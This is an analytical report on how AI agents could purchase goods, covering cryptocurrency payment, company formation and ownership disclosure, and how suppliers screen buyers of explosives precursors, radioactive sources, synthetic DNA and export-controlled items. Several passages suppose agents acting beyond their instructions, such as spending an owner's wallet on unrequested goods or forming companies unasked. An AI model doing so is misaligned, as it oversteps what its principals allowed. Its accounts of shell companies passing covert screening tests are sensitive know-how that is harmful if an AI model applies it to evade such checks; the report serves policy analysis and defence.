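The costs are, in order, running the AI model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. A hypothetical agent with the first system's income and the second's running costs would spend about $168 on a week of continuous work and have about $32 left, so it would need about three months to save for a $400 laptop.

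Even this may be generous, because the blog earnings came through a platform, and platforms generally pay into someone's account. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025 and newer models are considerably more capable, so it is weak evidence of what agents could earn now. Qu and colleagues also point out that a self-funding agent can still depend on a server or an account registered in someone's name. If the provider closes that account, the agent may stop working however much money it has.

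An agent that already has access to its owner's wallet can buy physical goods the owner didn't ask for, without earning any money itself. It may therefore be a more immediate concern than an agent that funds itself.

### Does a delivery address restore identity?

As people often point out, the need for a delivery address limits how anonymously an AI agent can order physical goods. But an address identifies the buyer less reliably than a bank account does, because the name on the label may belong to someone who has never heard of the buyer. An address is therefore more useful for tracing an order afterwards than for stopping it beforehand, and reshipping can make it less useful for tracing too.

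Cryptocurrency may also weaken the merchant's own checks. It has no chargebacks, so once the payment arrives, the shop has little financial reason to care who sent it. (For the same reason, an honest owner whose laptop never arrives can't turn to a card issuer for a refund.)

In the invented example from the first section, an order that should be blocked had a 6.75% chance of passing four checks. Suppose the strictest check, which 30% of such orders passed, was the card issuer's. Paying with cryptocurrency removes that check and raises the chance to 22.5%. If the merchant also drops a check that stopped half of these orders, the chance doubles to 45%. The increase would be smaller where the seller has other reasons to be careful, such as sanctions law or the danger of the goods, but the example shows that removing even one check out of several can let many more of these orders through.

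When a buyer pays in cryptocurrency, the delivery address can make up for some of the lost identity checks, but how much depends on who is buying. An owner who has a laptop sent to her home has told the shop where she lives, so paying in cryptocurrency hides little. Someone who misuses an agent to obtain goods must collect the parcel or find a person who will. An agent acting outside its instructions has no home address and can't physically accept a parcel, so it needs a person to receive the goods, though cryptocurrency makes it easier to pay that person.

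The claim that cryptocurrency frees agents from human identity is strongest when nothing has to be physically delivered, as with data, computing power or a gift-card code. It is also fairly strong when an agent pays someone to do physical work, because the worker can buy the materials under their own name. Among purchases of physical goods, it is strongest for cheap, unrestricted items from a seller that takes cryptocurrency directly and has no reason to ask what they are for. Many of the people who benefit will be honest. The World Bank estimates that about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account, and an agent with a stablecoin wallet could shop online for some of them.

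The claim that cryptocurrency removes identity checks is much weaker for goods whose sellers choose their customers. A supplier that sells only to established businesses will ask for a company name and registration details before it discusses payment, so a buyer needs these even if it has enough cryptocurrency to pay.

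## Company formation and ownership rules as a gate to business-only suppliers

Many wholesalers, equipment makers and laboratory suppliers won't open an account for a private individual, whatever the payment method. To buy from them, an agent has to act for a company. Forming a company is cheap, and in much of the US the state doesn't check anyone's identity, so a supplier learns little about who is buying from the fact that a company exists. But a new company has no history, and a history is harder to obtain than a registration number.

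### What suppliers ask of business customers

Suppliers that sell only to organisations do so mostly for commercial reasons. Businesses order in bulk and reorder, and in the EU they lack a consumer's right to cancel. A supplier that ships first and sends an invoice payable in 30 days wants a customer it can sue for non-payment. A US seller also needs a certificate from the buyer to leave sales tax off goods bought for resale. An EU seller that charges no VAT to a business in another member state may owe the tax itself if the buyer's VAT number proves invalid. Some products also require trained users or a licensed site.

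An application for a trade account therefore tends to ask for the same few things.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | A company register | Someone filed the forms and the company still exists |
| Tax number | A tax authority | The company registered for tax |
| Business address | The applicant | Post arrives there, if the supplier checks |
| Website | The applicant | Someone paid for a domain name |
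| Trade references | Other suppliers | The company has bought goods and paid for them |

The registration and tax numbers prove only that someone filed the paperwork. The address can belong to a firm that receives post for hundreds of companies, and an AI model can write a plausible website in minutes. Trade references are the best evidence in this list that a business is real, because they take months of ordinary trading to acquire, but only if the supplier finds the referees' contact details itself.

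A strict demand for references also shuts out honest newcomers, such as a three-week-old laboratory that has none. The supplier may instead ask a director of the new company to guarantee its debts personally, which ties a named person to the order. Or it may take payment in advance, which removes the credit risk but, as with cryptocurrency, leaves the supplier with much less reason to ask who is paying. Suppliers of dangerous goods have other reasons to ask, and US government investigators have tested them using fictitious companies. Under export law, suppliers also have to consider who owns the buyer.

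### Forming a company in Delaware and in the UK

Delaware is a popular state in which to form a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners generally aren't liable for its debts. It typically works like this:

1. The founder picks a name and hires a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers for the company.
2. She files a certificate with the company's name and the agent's name and address. The state charges a little over $100 and usually takes a few days, or less for an extra fee. The certificate need not say who owns or manages the company.
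3. The owners sign an operating agreement, a private contract on how to run the company. Nobody files it with the state.
4. The company gets a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service, free and often within minutes. The application must name a responsible person, but tax records are confidential, so a supplier sees only the number.
5. The company opens a bank account. The bank identifies anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and one person who controls it.

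The state never asks for proof of identity, so the first serious check is often the bank's. An agent can prepare everything that comes before that check.

In the UK, each director first proves their identity through the government's free online login or an authorised firm, such as an accountant, and receives a personal code. The application then lists a UK address, at least one human director, the shareholders and the "people with significant control", broadly those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Online registration costs £100 and usually takes about a day. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), a company can't be formed until its directors have verified their identities, but the people who control it can do so up to 14 days after it is formed.

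A supplier can look up a UK company's directors for free. It can ask a Delaware LLC who its owners are, but has no public record to check the answer against. Even in the UK, a verified director may be lending her name to someone else, so the supplier can use the register to find a person to question, but not to prove that she decided to buy.

### Global Shell Games

Many founders pay a firm called a formation agent to file the paperwork for them. The Financial Action Task Force's standards require that authorities be able to trace any company to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In practice, this has depended on formation agents collecting identity documents. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether they did.

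Around 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to form a company, stressed confidentiality, and in nearly all versions asked which identity documents he would need. In the control version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Sweden or New Zealand. Other versions, assigned at random, raised the apparent risk, mentioned the rules or offered extra money.

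Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and 22% asked for no identification at all. About one in 12 of all emails sent, including those that got no reply, produced an offer of a company without identification. The researchers call this 12 the "Dodgy Shopping Count". It is the average number of attempts per success, which is 1/p in the first section's model.

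Agents in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, did worst. A customer had to approach only about 10 of them to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in tax havens. In a separate US sample, 41.5% of the agents that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 US agents met the full standard. This is probably because rich countries pressed tax havens to regulate formation agents while the US left its own unlicensed. Several countries that regulate formation agents had near-perfect records.

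The international sample also shows how agents responded to different customers.

| Version of the email | No reply | Offer without any ID | Demand for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Legal penalties mentioned | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Extra payment offered | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

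Most formation agents that stayed silent also ignored a later, innocuous inquiry, so silence is weak evidence of caution. But the inquiry versions were randomly assigned, so the additional 13 percentage points of non-response to the terrorism version probably do reflect agents avoiding a suspicious customer. Agents that replied to risky customers did not ask for more proof, although international rules expect them to. The study's summary emphasizes that fewer agents demanded certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra. But the table shows that fewer agents also offered to form a company without any ID, which suggests a milder conclusion.

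The study measured what agents offered by email, and some might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. It is also old, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat in 2020 and 2021. In the repeat, 10% of about 5,400 approaches drew offers without ID, up from 8.7% in the first round. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers treat the decline in identity checks as tentative because they had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time and some firms had left the business, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of new rules.

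They also compared the strictness of each country's laws in 2010 with what its formation agents did. They describe the relationship as relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in agents' practice between countries. The US was the largest exception, where practice was far weaker than expected from its laws.

A company usually also needs a bank account to buy anything expensive. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies (companies with no business of their own) and asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. Some had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and others looked harmless. The 2022 paper reports that banks, like formation agents, were remarkably insensitive to the difference. This weakens the case for leaving the identity check to the bank, as Delaware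 in effect does.

### Who must disclose a company's owners in late 2026

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which would have created a national database of company owners in the US. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US, and a final rule made this permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The exemption applies even if foreigners own the company, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). FinCEN has also announced that it will delete the information US persons already reported.

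Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report their non-US owners, unless another exemption applies. A federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025, and National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) predicts further lawsuits because FinCEN's rule greatly narrows a law that remains in force.

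The public could never search this database, so the exemption doesn't reduce what an ordinary supplier can check. It does make attribution harder, because an investigator who traces an order to an LLC now has to find the owner through the company's bank, registered agent or tax filings, each of which may require a separate legal request. The National Law Review article notes that banks must still check their customers' ownership themselves.

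New York passed its own disclosure law for LLCs but tied its definitions to the federal rules. When FinCEN narrowed the federal definitions, the legislature passed a bill to restore the state law's scope, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor's Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). She objected to imposing a duty that federal law does not, as Campolo, Middleton & McCormick's *New York LLC Transparency Act* reports. Since January 2026 the law has applied only to LLCs formed abroad and authorised to do business in New York. Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) puts foreign companies at 0.04% of all LLCs in the US. The group campaigned for the bill, but the law would cover very few companies even if the true share were ten times higher.

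The UK, by contrast, has tightened its checks. Its register used to accept filings without proof, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention an entry for a Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". Compulsory identity checks began on 18 November 2025, with a transition year for existing directors. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4% were in a compliance or enforcement process. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 86% of those due, leaving roughly two million overdue. It also said that better detection had prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations, though it did not credit identity checks alone.

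Enforcement has been mild so far. The first three directors convicted under the new rules were fined between £80 and £307. One had verified his own identity but allowed an unverified colleague to keep acting as a director, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026). Failing to verify does not generally invalidate a director's actions, according to Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026). That protects a supplier that has already shipped the goods. The first phase also left out limited partnerships and companies that serve as directors of other companies, whose checks were to follow later, according to Miller's *Company directors to provide identity verification from November* (2025).

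A 2024 directive also requires EU countries' national registers to verify what companies report about their owners. Countries must largely implement it by 10 July 2027. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to such registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. The directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, who can include someone who is about to do business with a company and wants to rule out a link to money laundering. A supplier may therefore be able to look up a European customer's owners, but it will need to apply and give a reason.

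### Can software control a company?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a company need not have a human owner, although ownership rules are written as if there is always a person to find. In outline, a founder forms an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then gives up her membership. The company can still own property and make contracts, so the program can in effect do both. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes this as giving software the basic capabilities of legal personhood under existing law.

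The difficult step is removing the last member. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws allows a company to continue for only 90 days without members. In an article for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) suggests keeping a member whose contract forbids her to change the agreement. He asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands who may act only unanimously. He adds that courts normally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive jurisdiction would be enough.

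Lynn LoPucki of UCLA largely accepts that such companies are possible and considers them dangerous. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, gives four reasons why company law is vulnerable:

- Algorithms can lawfully control US LLCs and most types of company elsewhere.
- Companies can easily move from one legal system to another.
- Governments, especially in the US, can't tell who controls the companies they register.
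- Jurisdictions compete to attract companies, so none can effectively forbid algorithmic control.

FinCEN's exemption has strengthened the third point. The fourth now looks overstated for the UK, where a company must have a human director and the state now checks that director's identity. But the UK can't impose that rule on a company formed in Delaware, which can still order from British suppliers.

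A common objection is that courts would refuse to accept a company with no people in it, because it is too far outside legal experience or because judges would fear the consequences. Bayern rejects this as a reading of the statutes. But courts have other ways to reach the people behind a company, such as setting aside limited liability when someone uses it for fraud. In 2023 a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, a group whose token holders voted on how to run trading software, as an association that a regulator could sue, and imposed a penalty of about $640,000. Ooki DAO had human voters, so the case doesn't settle what a court would do with a company with no people.

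*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that making an AI system a legal person could let its manufacturer argue that the system should pay for the harm it causes, even if the system owns nothing with which to compensate the victim. It also argues that there is no commercial need for the change, since software can already make contracts on behalf of people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a compromise called the "A-corp", a company that AI systems would run but humans would own, so that someone could always be held to account. This would require reliable ownership records, but the same article notes that many states' LLC laws do not require companies to disclose their owners.

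An agent could also set up a company without its principal asking for one. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes a hypothetical firm, Parent, Inc., that tells an AI tool to generate profit. The tool forms a company and sells medical software through it. The paper says the tool is clearly Parent's property but leaves the status of the new company open. A supplier with an order from that company would see a valid registration number and might never hear of Parent.

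Nobody seems to have publicly documented a company that software controls with no person behind it. Wyoming (since 2021) and the Marshall Islands (since 2022) let organisations that run partly on blockchain software register as legal entities, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the law recognises the organisation, not the software. Even Luna's shop has Andon Labs behind it. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because US states record little about who controls companies.

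In practice there is little reason to set up a company without people, which would still struggle to open a bank account. An owner can lawfully achieve much the same result by forming an ordinary company, passing the bank's check and then letting an agent run it unsupervised. Neither Delaware's register nor the UK's would show that software was making the decisions.

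## How suppliers of hazardous goods screen their customers

A registered company with enough money can buy most products without saying why it wants them. For some hazardous goods, suppliers screen their customers, either because the law requires it or because they choose to. Customer screening means checking who a buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the goods. It is the main safeguard against someone who orders dangerous goods in their own name and with their own card.

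Covert tests of such screening have mostly gone badly for the sellers, and rather better for authorities that visit a buyer's premises.

### From identity to a report

Suppose a small, newly founded laboratory asks its agent to order a hazardous chemical. A careful supplier goes through roughly these stages:

1. **Identity.** The supplier establishes which person is responsible for the order.
2. **Affiliation.** The supplier confirms that this person works for the laboratory, using contact details it has found for itself.
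3. **Legitimate use.** It asks what the chemical is for, and considers whether the answer fits the laboratory's work and the amount ordered.
4. **Delivery site.** It checks that the parcel is going to premises where that work could take place.
5. **Escalation.** If an answer is missing or doesn't fit, a trained employee takes over from the software and may speak to the customer or to the laboratory's safety officer.
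6. **Refusal.** If the doubts remain, the supplier declines the order.
7. **Report.** It tells the authorities about the attempt, even though it sold nothing.

Suppliers also compare names with government lists of restricted parties, mainly for exports.

Escalation is necessary because nearly everyone whose order looks odd is honest. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a person who plans to cause harm. Its software flags 90% of harmful orders and 1% of honest ones, so it flags about 1,000 honest orders and probably the harmful one. Refusing every flagged order would turn away about 1,000 honest customers. Having an employee spend an hour checking each one instead would take about half a working year. Recognising the harmful order among about 1,000 is still hard, but far easier than finding it among 100,000.

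Reports matter because a refused buyer can go to another supplier that doesn't know about the refusal. An authority that receives reports from both suppliers can connect the two attempts.

### Legal duties, voluntary codes and neither

How many of these stages a supplier goes through depends largely on the goods and the country.

| Goods and place | Status of screening | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|
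| Explosives precursors, EU | Legal duty | The seller checks identity, business and intended use |
| Explosives precursors, US | Mostly voluntary | The seller decides, with government advice |
| Radioactive sources, US | Legal duty | A regulator checks the buyer, and the seller checks the buyer's licence |
| Synthetic DNA, US, federally funded buyers | Condition of funding | A certified supplier checks the customer and the order |
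| Synthetic DNA, US, other buyers | Voluntary industry code | Members check the customer and the order |
| Synthetic DNA, UK | Voluntary government guidance | Suppliers and users follow it if they choose |
| Most ordinary laboratory equipment | Neither | The supplier decides |

Explosives precursors are chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be made into explosives. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying restricted precursors, though member states may license individuals to buy some of them. A company counts as the general public if it buys for a purpose unrelated to its business, so a registration number alone doesn't show that it may buy them.

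Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, for each sale to a professional user, the seller must ask for the customer's line of business, company details and intended use, and for proof of identity from the person entitled to represent the customer. The law relaxes this requirement for regular customers whom the seller has checked recently. According to the European Parliament, the seller must keep these records for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) contain advice for both on applying the rules.

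These rules replaced a weaker version that let some countries rely on registering sales. When it proposed the change, the European Commission said that registration did not deter criminals and that companies could obtain precursors they had no professional need for.

The US has no general federal equivalent. Its chemical-security programme, which Congress let lapse in July 2023, dealt mainly with how sites protected the dangerous chemicals they held and vetted people with access to them. It was never a full system for screening customers, so its lapse had a limited effect on customer screening. Federal law still requires a licence or permit to buy finished explosives. For explosive precursors, the government has relied heavily on asking shops to notice and report suspicious purchases.

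### Radioactive sources and the GAO's tests

In the US, hospitals, factories, researchers and other buyers need a licence before they can buy sealed radioactive sources. Most states, known as Agreement States, issue these licences under an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues them in the remaining states. The licensing authority does most of the customer screening, including examining the applicant's premises, staff and plans, so the seller only has to check that the buyer is licensed.

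A fictitious buyer could therefore get past either the authority or the seller. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested both.

| Year of report | Attempts | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two licence applications | One granted; GAO withdrew the other when the state planned a visit | The NRC told staff to meet or visit unknown applicants |
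| 2016 | Three licence applications | One granted, two refused | Regulators retrained licensing staff |
| 2022 | Purchases from two vendors | Both vendors sold | The NRC was already drafting a rule on verifying licences |

In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a company that existed only on paper, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) then obtained offers from suppliers. A state that wanted to see the company's premises never had to decide whether to license it, because the company had no premises to show.

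Visits did not fully solve the problem. In 2016 GAO found the NRC's requirements "effective in two out of our three cases", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*. In the third case, the regulator accepted assurances about what the organisation would do once it had its licence. GAO then secured commitments from sellers but did not take delivery, so the article's headline overstates the result. The cases suggest that a visit is useful only if the inspector refuses to license a site that isn't ready.

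The 2016 report also criticised the second check because the NRC did not require sellers to verify licences for the lowest-risk of the three categories tested, according to Exchange Monitor. In 2022 GAO investigators demonstrated the risk by using shell companies and fraudulent licences to buy from two vendors. They then made sure that the material went safely back to the vendors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*.

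GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to confirm these licences with the authority that issued them. The NRC replied that it had ordered work on such a rule in December 2021, seven months before GAO published its report (NRC, 2023). Daniel Dorman, its executive director for operations, added that the Agreement States would help write and implement the rule. Their involvement made sense because they would have to answer many of the vendors' inquiries, but it also made the process slow.

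The two agencies disagreed about urgency because they count harm differently. HSToday reports that NRC officials said they could immediately order vendors to verify licences by phone, but that the consequences of an attack with lower-risk material would not justify such an order. GAO also counts the cost of evacuations and lost business, which it says could reach billions of dollars. I think GAO has the better argument, because a phone call costs so little.

 

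GAO's 2024 follow-up, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, asked Congress to direct the NRC to strengthen verification and to consider socioeconomic harm in its decisions. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

These tests are too small to give a failure rate. If two out of two purchases succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 100%. GAO was also looking for weak points rather than sampling ordinary sales. But one success shows that a gap exists. Asking the issuer works as a remedy however convincing the paperwork is.

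### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA made to their specification. Most of it is harmless, but some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, so suppliers screen the order as well as the customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the process from the perspective of a company that sells DNA. The supplier checks the order for sequences of concern, and if it finds one, investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

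Screening in the gene synthesis industry began as self-regulation. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for screening, record-keeping and alerting the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Companies outside the consortium did not have to follow the protocol.

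In April 2024 the White House issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids. As a condition of funding, buyers with federal life-science grants were to use only suppliers that followed it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. When an order raised concern, suppliers had to consider the individual, their affiliation, their need for the sequence and any warning signs. Suppliers showed that they complied by publishing a statement or sending one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but nobody had to check that the statement was true.

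The best-known test suggests that this was a serious weakness. In research published in 2024, a group at MIT placed disguised orders with 38 DNA providers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped. The test involved no functioning pathogen. Unlike GAO's two purchases, 38 attempts are enough for a rough estimate. If these providers were typical, between about 82% and 99% of providers would have failed the same test. They wouldn't necessarily miss the same share of all risky orders, because the researchers deliberately made theirs hard to recognise.

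A separate study, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested screening software without ordering anything. Some protein sequences that AI had redesigned could evade the software. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before publication, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study tested the check on orders and did not measure how well suppliers judge customers.

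An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, argued that they should replace self-certification with independent testing. The new policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026, and it does this. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements:

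- Federally funded buyers may purchase synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will run its own covert-style tests of suppliers and screening software.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

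The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts the money will arrive in time, although he calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. The policy also does not cover buyers without federal funding. A supplier that serves both groups may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

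A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and apply the combined law to every supplier that sells in the US.

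The UK published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. By August 2026, ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and report warning signs, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). National rules have limited reach when DNA is easy to ship, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep selling to American customers.

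### What an automated buyer changes

Fluent correspondence used to be modest evidence that a buyer knew the field. EU law, for example, treats a customer who seems unfamiliar with the intended use of a precursor as a possible warning sign. An AI model can now write a competent explanation for almost any purchase, so a supplier learns less from a well-written email. This helps some honest buyers, such as scientists whose poor written English used to attract suspicion.

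An agent can also contact many suppliers with almost no effort. This helps laboratories compare prices, but it puts pressure on the employees who handle escalated orders. If inquiries triple and staffing stays the same, each employee has a third of the time for each case. Suppliers can limit this pressure by requiring a verified customer account before they answer detailed questions. Reports also help, because they let an authority see patterns across many inquiries. Under the new US policy, verified screening services will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities, so reporting won't depend entirely on each supplier's judgement.

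Checks that use information from outside the conversation lose much less of their effectiveness when the buyer uses an AI agent, because they don't depend on how well the buyer writes. A regulator that looks up a licence in its own records gets the same answer whether a person or an agent sent the application. An inspector who visits the site can see whether the room is empty. A supplier can call a laboratory's safety officer on the institution's published number and ask whether they know about the order.

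Screening is harder when an agent inside a real laboratory orders something nobody asked for. The institution exists, its licence is valid and its delivery address is correct, so the order will pass most of the screening stages. The agent may even supply a plausible intended use. A person at the laboratory can stop the order if they have to confirm it. The EU rule on precursors helps because it requires the seller to ask who is entitled to represent the customer, and that has to be an individual.

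Machines that make DNA inside the laboratory raise a similar problem, but without a delivery. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The check is therefore in the equipment and applies to both the agent and its owner.

### What stricter screening costs honest buyers

Gammack acknowledges that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. A large university can absorb most of this because it has a well-known name, a safety office and a purchasing department that suppliers already recognise. A three-person company has none of these, and a week's delay may hold up all of its work. Community laboratories and researchers in countries that suppliers know little about are likely to face even more questions.

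The new US penalties could make institutions more cautious than intended. According to NTI, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university may add its own approval step to every purchase. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

Large companies often support compulsory screening, and a sceptic could say they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues instead that uniform rules stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and that a larger market for screening lowers its price. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether small suppliers can buy screening cheaply or have to build it themselves.

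The case for screening rests on how expensive a pandemic is. Suppose compulsory screening costs $50 million a year, an invented figure, and an engineered pandemic would cost $5 trillion. Screening then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by

50 million / 5 trillion = 1 in 100,000

This threshold is very low, and screening plausibly meets it. But a change that small is impossible to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis can't settle the question for someone who thinks a capable attacker would find another route. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

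Suppliers can spare honest buyers much of the burden of screening. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that match a dangerous organism but pose no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A supplier can also verify a laboratory once and then question only orders that depart from its normal work. If a new laboratory has no references, visiting it or calling its landlord and safety officer gives better evidence than a longer form. These checks are also fairer, because an honest newcomer can pass them.

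*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets goals for 2030 that try to balance these aims. Its writers, Monrad, Janika and Tessa, work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. The goals are for more than 80% of DNA companies to screen orders and customers, for 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and for access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed the tests, 28% would still either not screen or fail. That is a large improvement on 36 out of 38, but it leaves enough weak suppliers that it matters whether a buyer can identify them. The paper therefore also calls for policies and disclosures that keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers are weak, so honest customers and researchers will learn less about how well individual suppliers perform.

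## Export screening: restricted parties and end use

An online shop that ships abroad has to question its customers much as suppliers of hazardous goods do, even when it sells ordinary products. Under US export law, a laptop can require a licence if the buyer is a restricted company.

The US rules also affect sellers in other countries, because they cover American goods resold from one foreign country to another and some foreign products made with US technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

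### Four questions about a sale abroad

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who the parties are and what they will do with it. This table compares the answers for a $400 laptop and for servers with advanced AI chips, both bound for Singapore.

| Question | Laptop | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | Lightly controlled | Tightly controlled |
| Where is it going? | No licence for Singapore | Licence, unless the recipient has US headquarters and reports to BIS |
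| Who are the parties? | Licence if one is on certain government lists | The same, and also if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| What will they do with it? | Licence if the seller knows of certain weapons or military uses | The same, and also if the seller knows that a data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to such companies |

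Companies in Singapore have needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips since a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For more than two years before that, they could buy the chips without one, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The test of where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters predates this rule, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

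One unfavourable answer is enough to require a licence. The laptop and its destination raise no difficulty, but BIS requires a licence to send some listed companies anything its rules cover. A shop's software can identify the item from the product catalogue and the destination from the delivery address. It needs reliable names to screen the parties, and it relies mostly on what the buyer says to establish the end use.

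### Matching names against the lists

Denied-party screening means checking the parties to a sale against government lists of people and firms under trade restrictions. The US government combines its main lists in the Consolidated Screening List. One of these lists, the Entity List, names companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

Screening software looks for names similar to those on restricted-party lists, because an exact search would miss too many restricted parties. It first removes minor differences, such as capital letters, accents and endings like "Ltd" or "GmbH". Then it gives each pair of names a similarity score, often based on how many letters must change to turn one into the other. If the score exceeds a threshold, an employee reviews the order.

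Names from other scripts are especially hard to match. The Chinese surname 張 is usually written Zhang in Mandarin and Cheung in Cantonese, which differ by three letters. Zhang and Zheng differ by only one letter but are different surnames. Software that only counts differing letters would therefore rank the wrong pair as the closer match, so better systems also store known variants. Place names need the same treatment. Amazon settled with the US Treasury in 2020 over sanctions violations. Among other failures, its screening had not flagged an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because the software did not recognise that spelling of Crimea.

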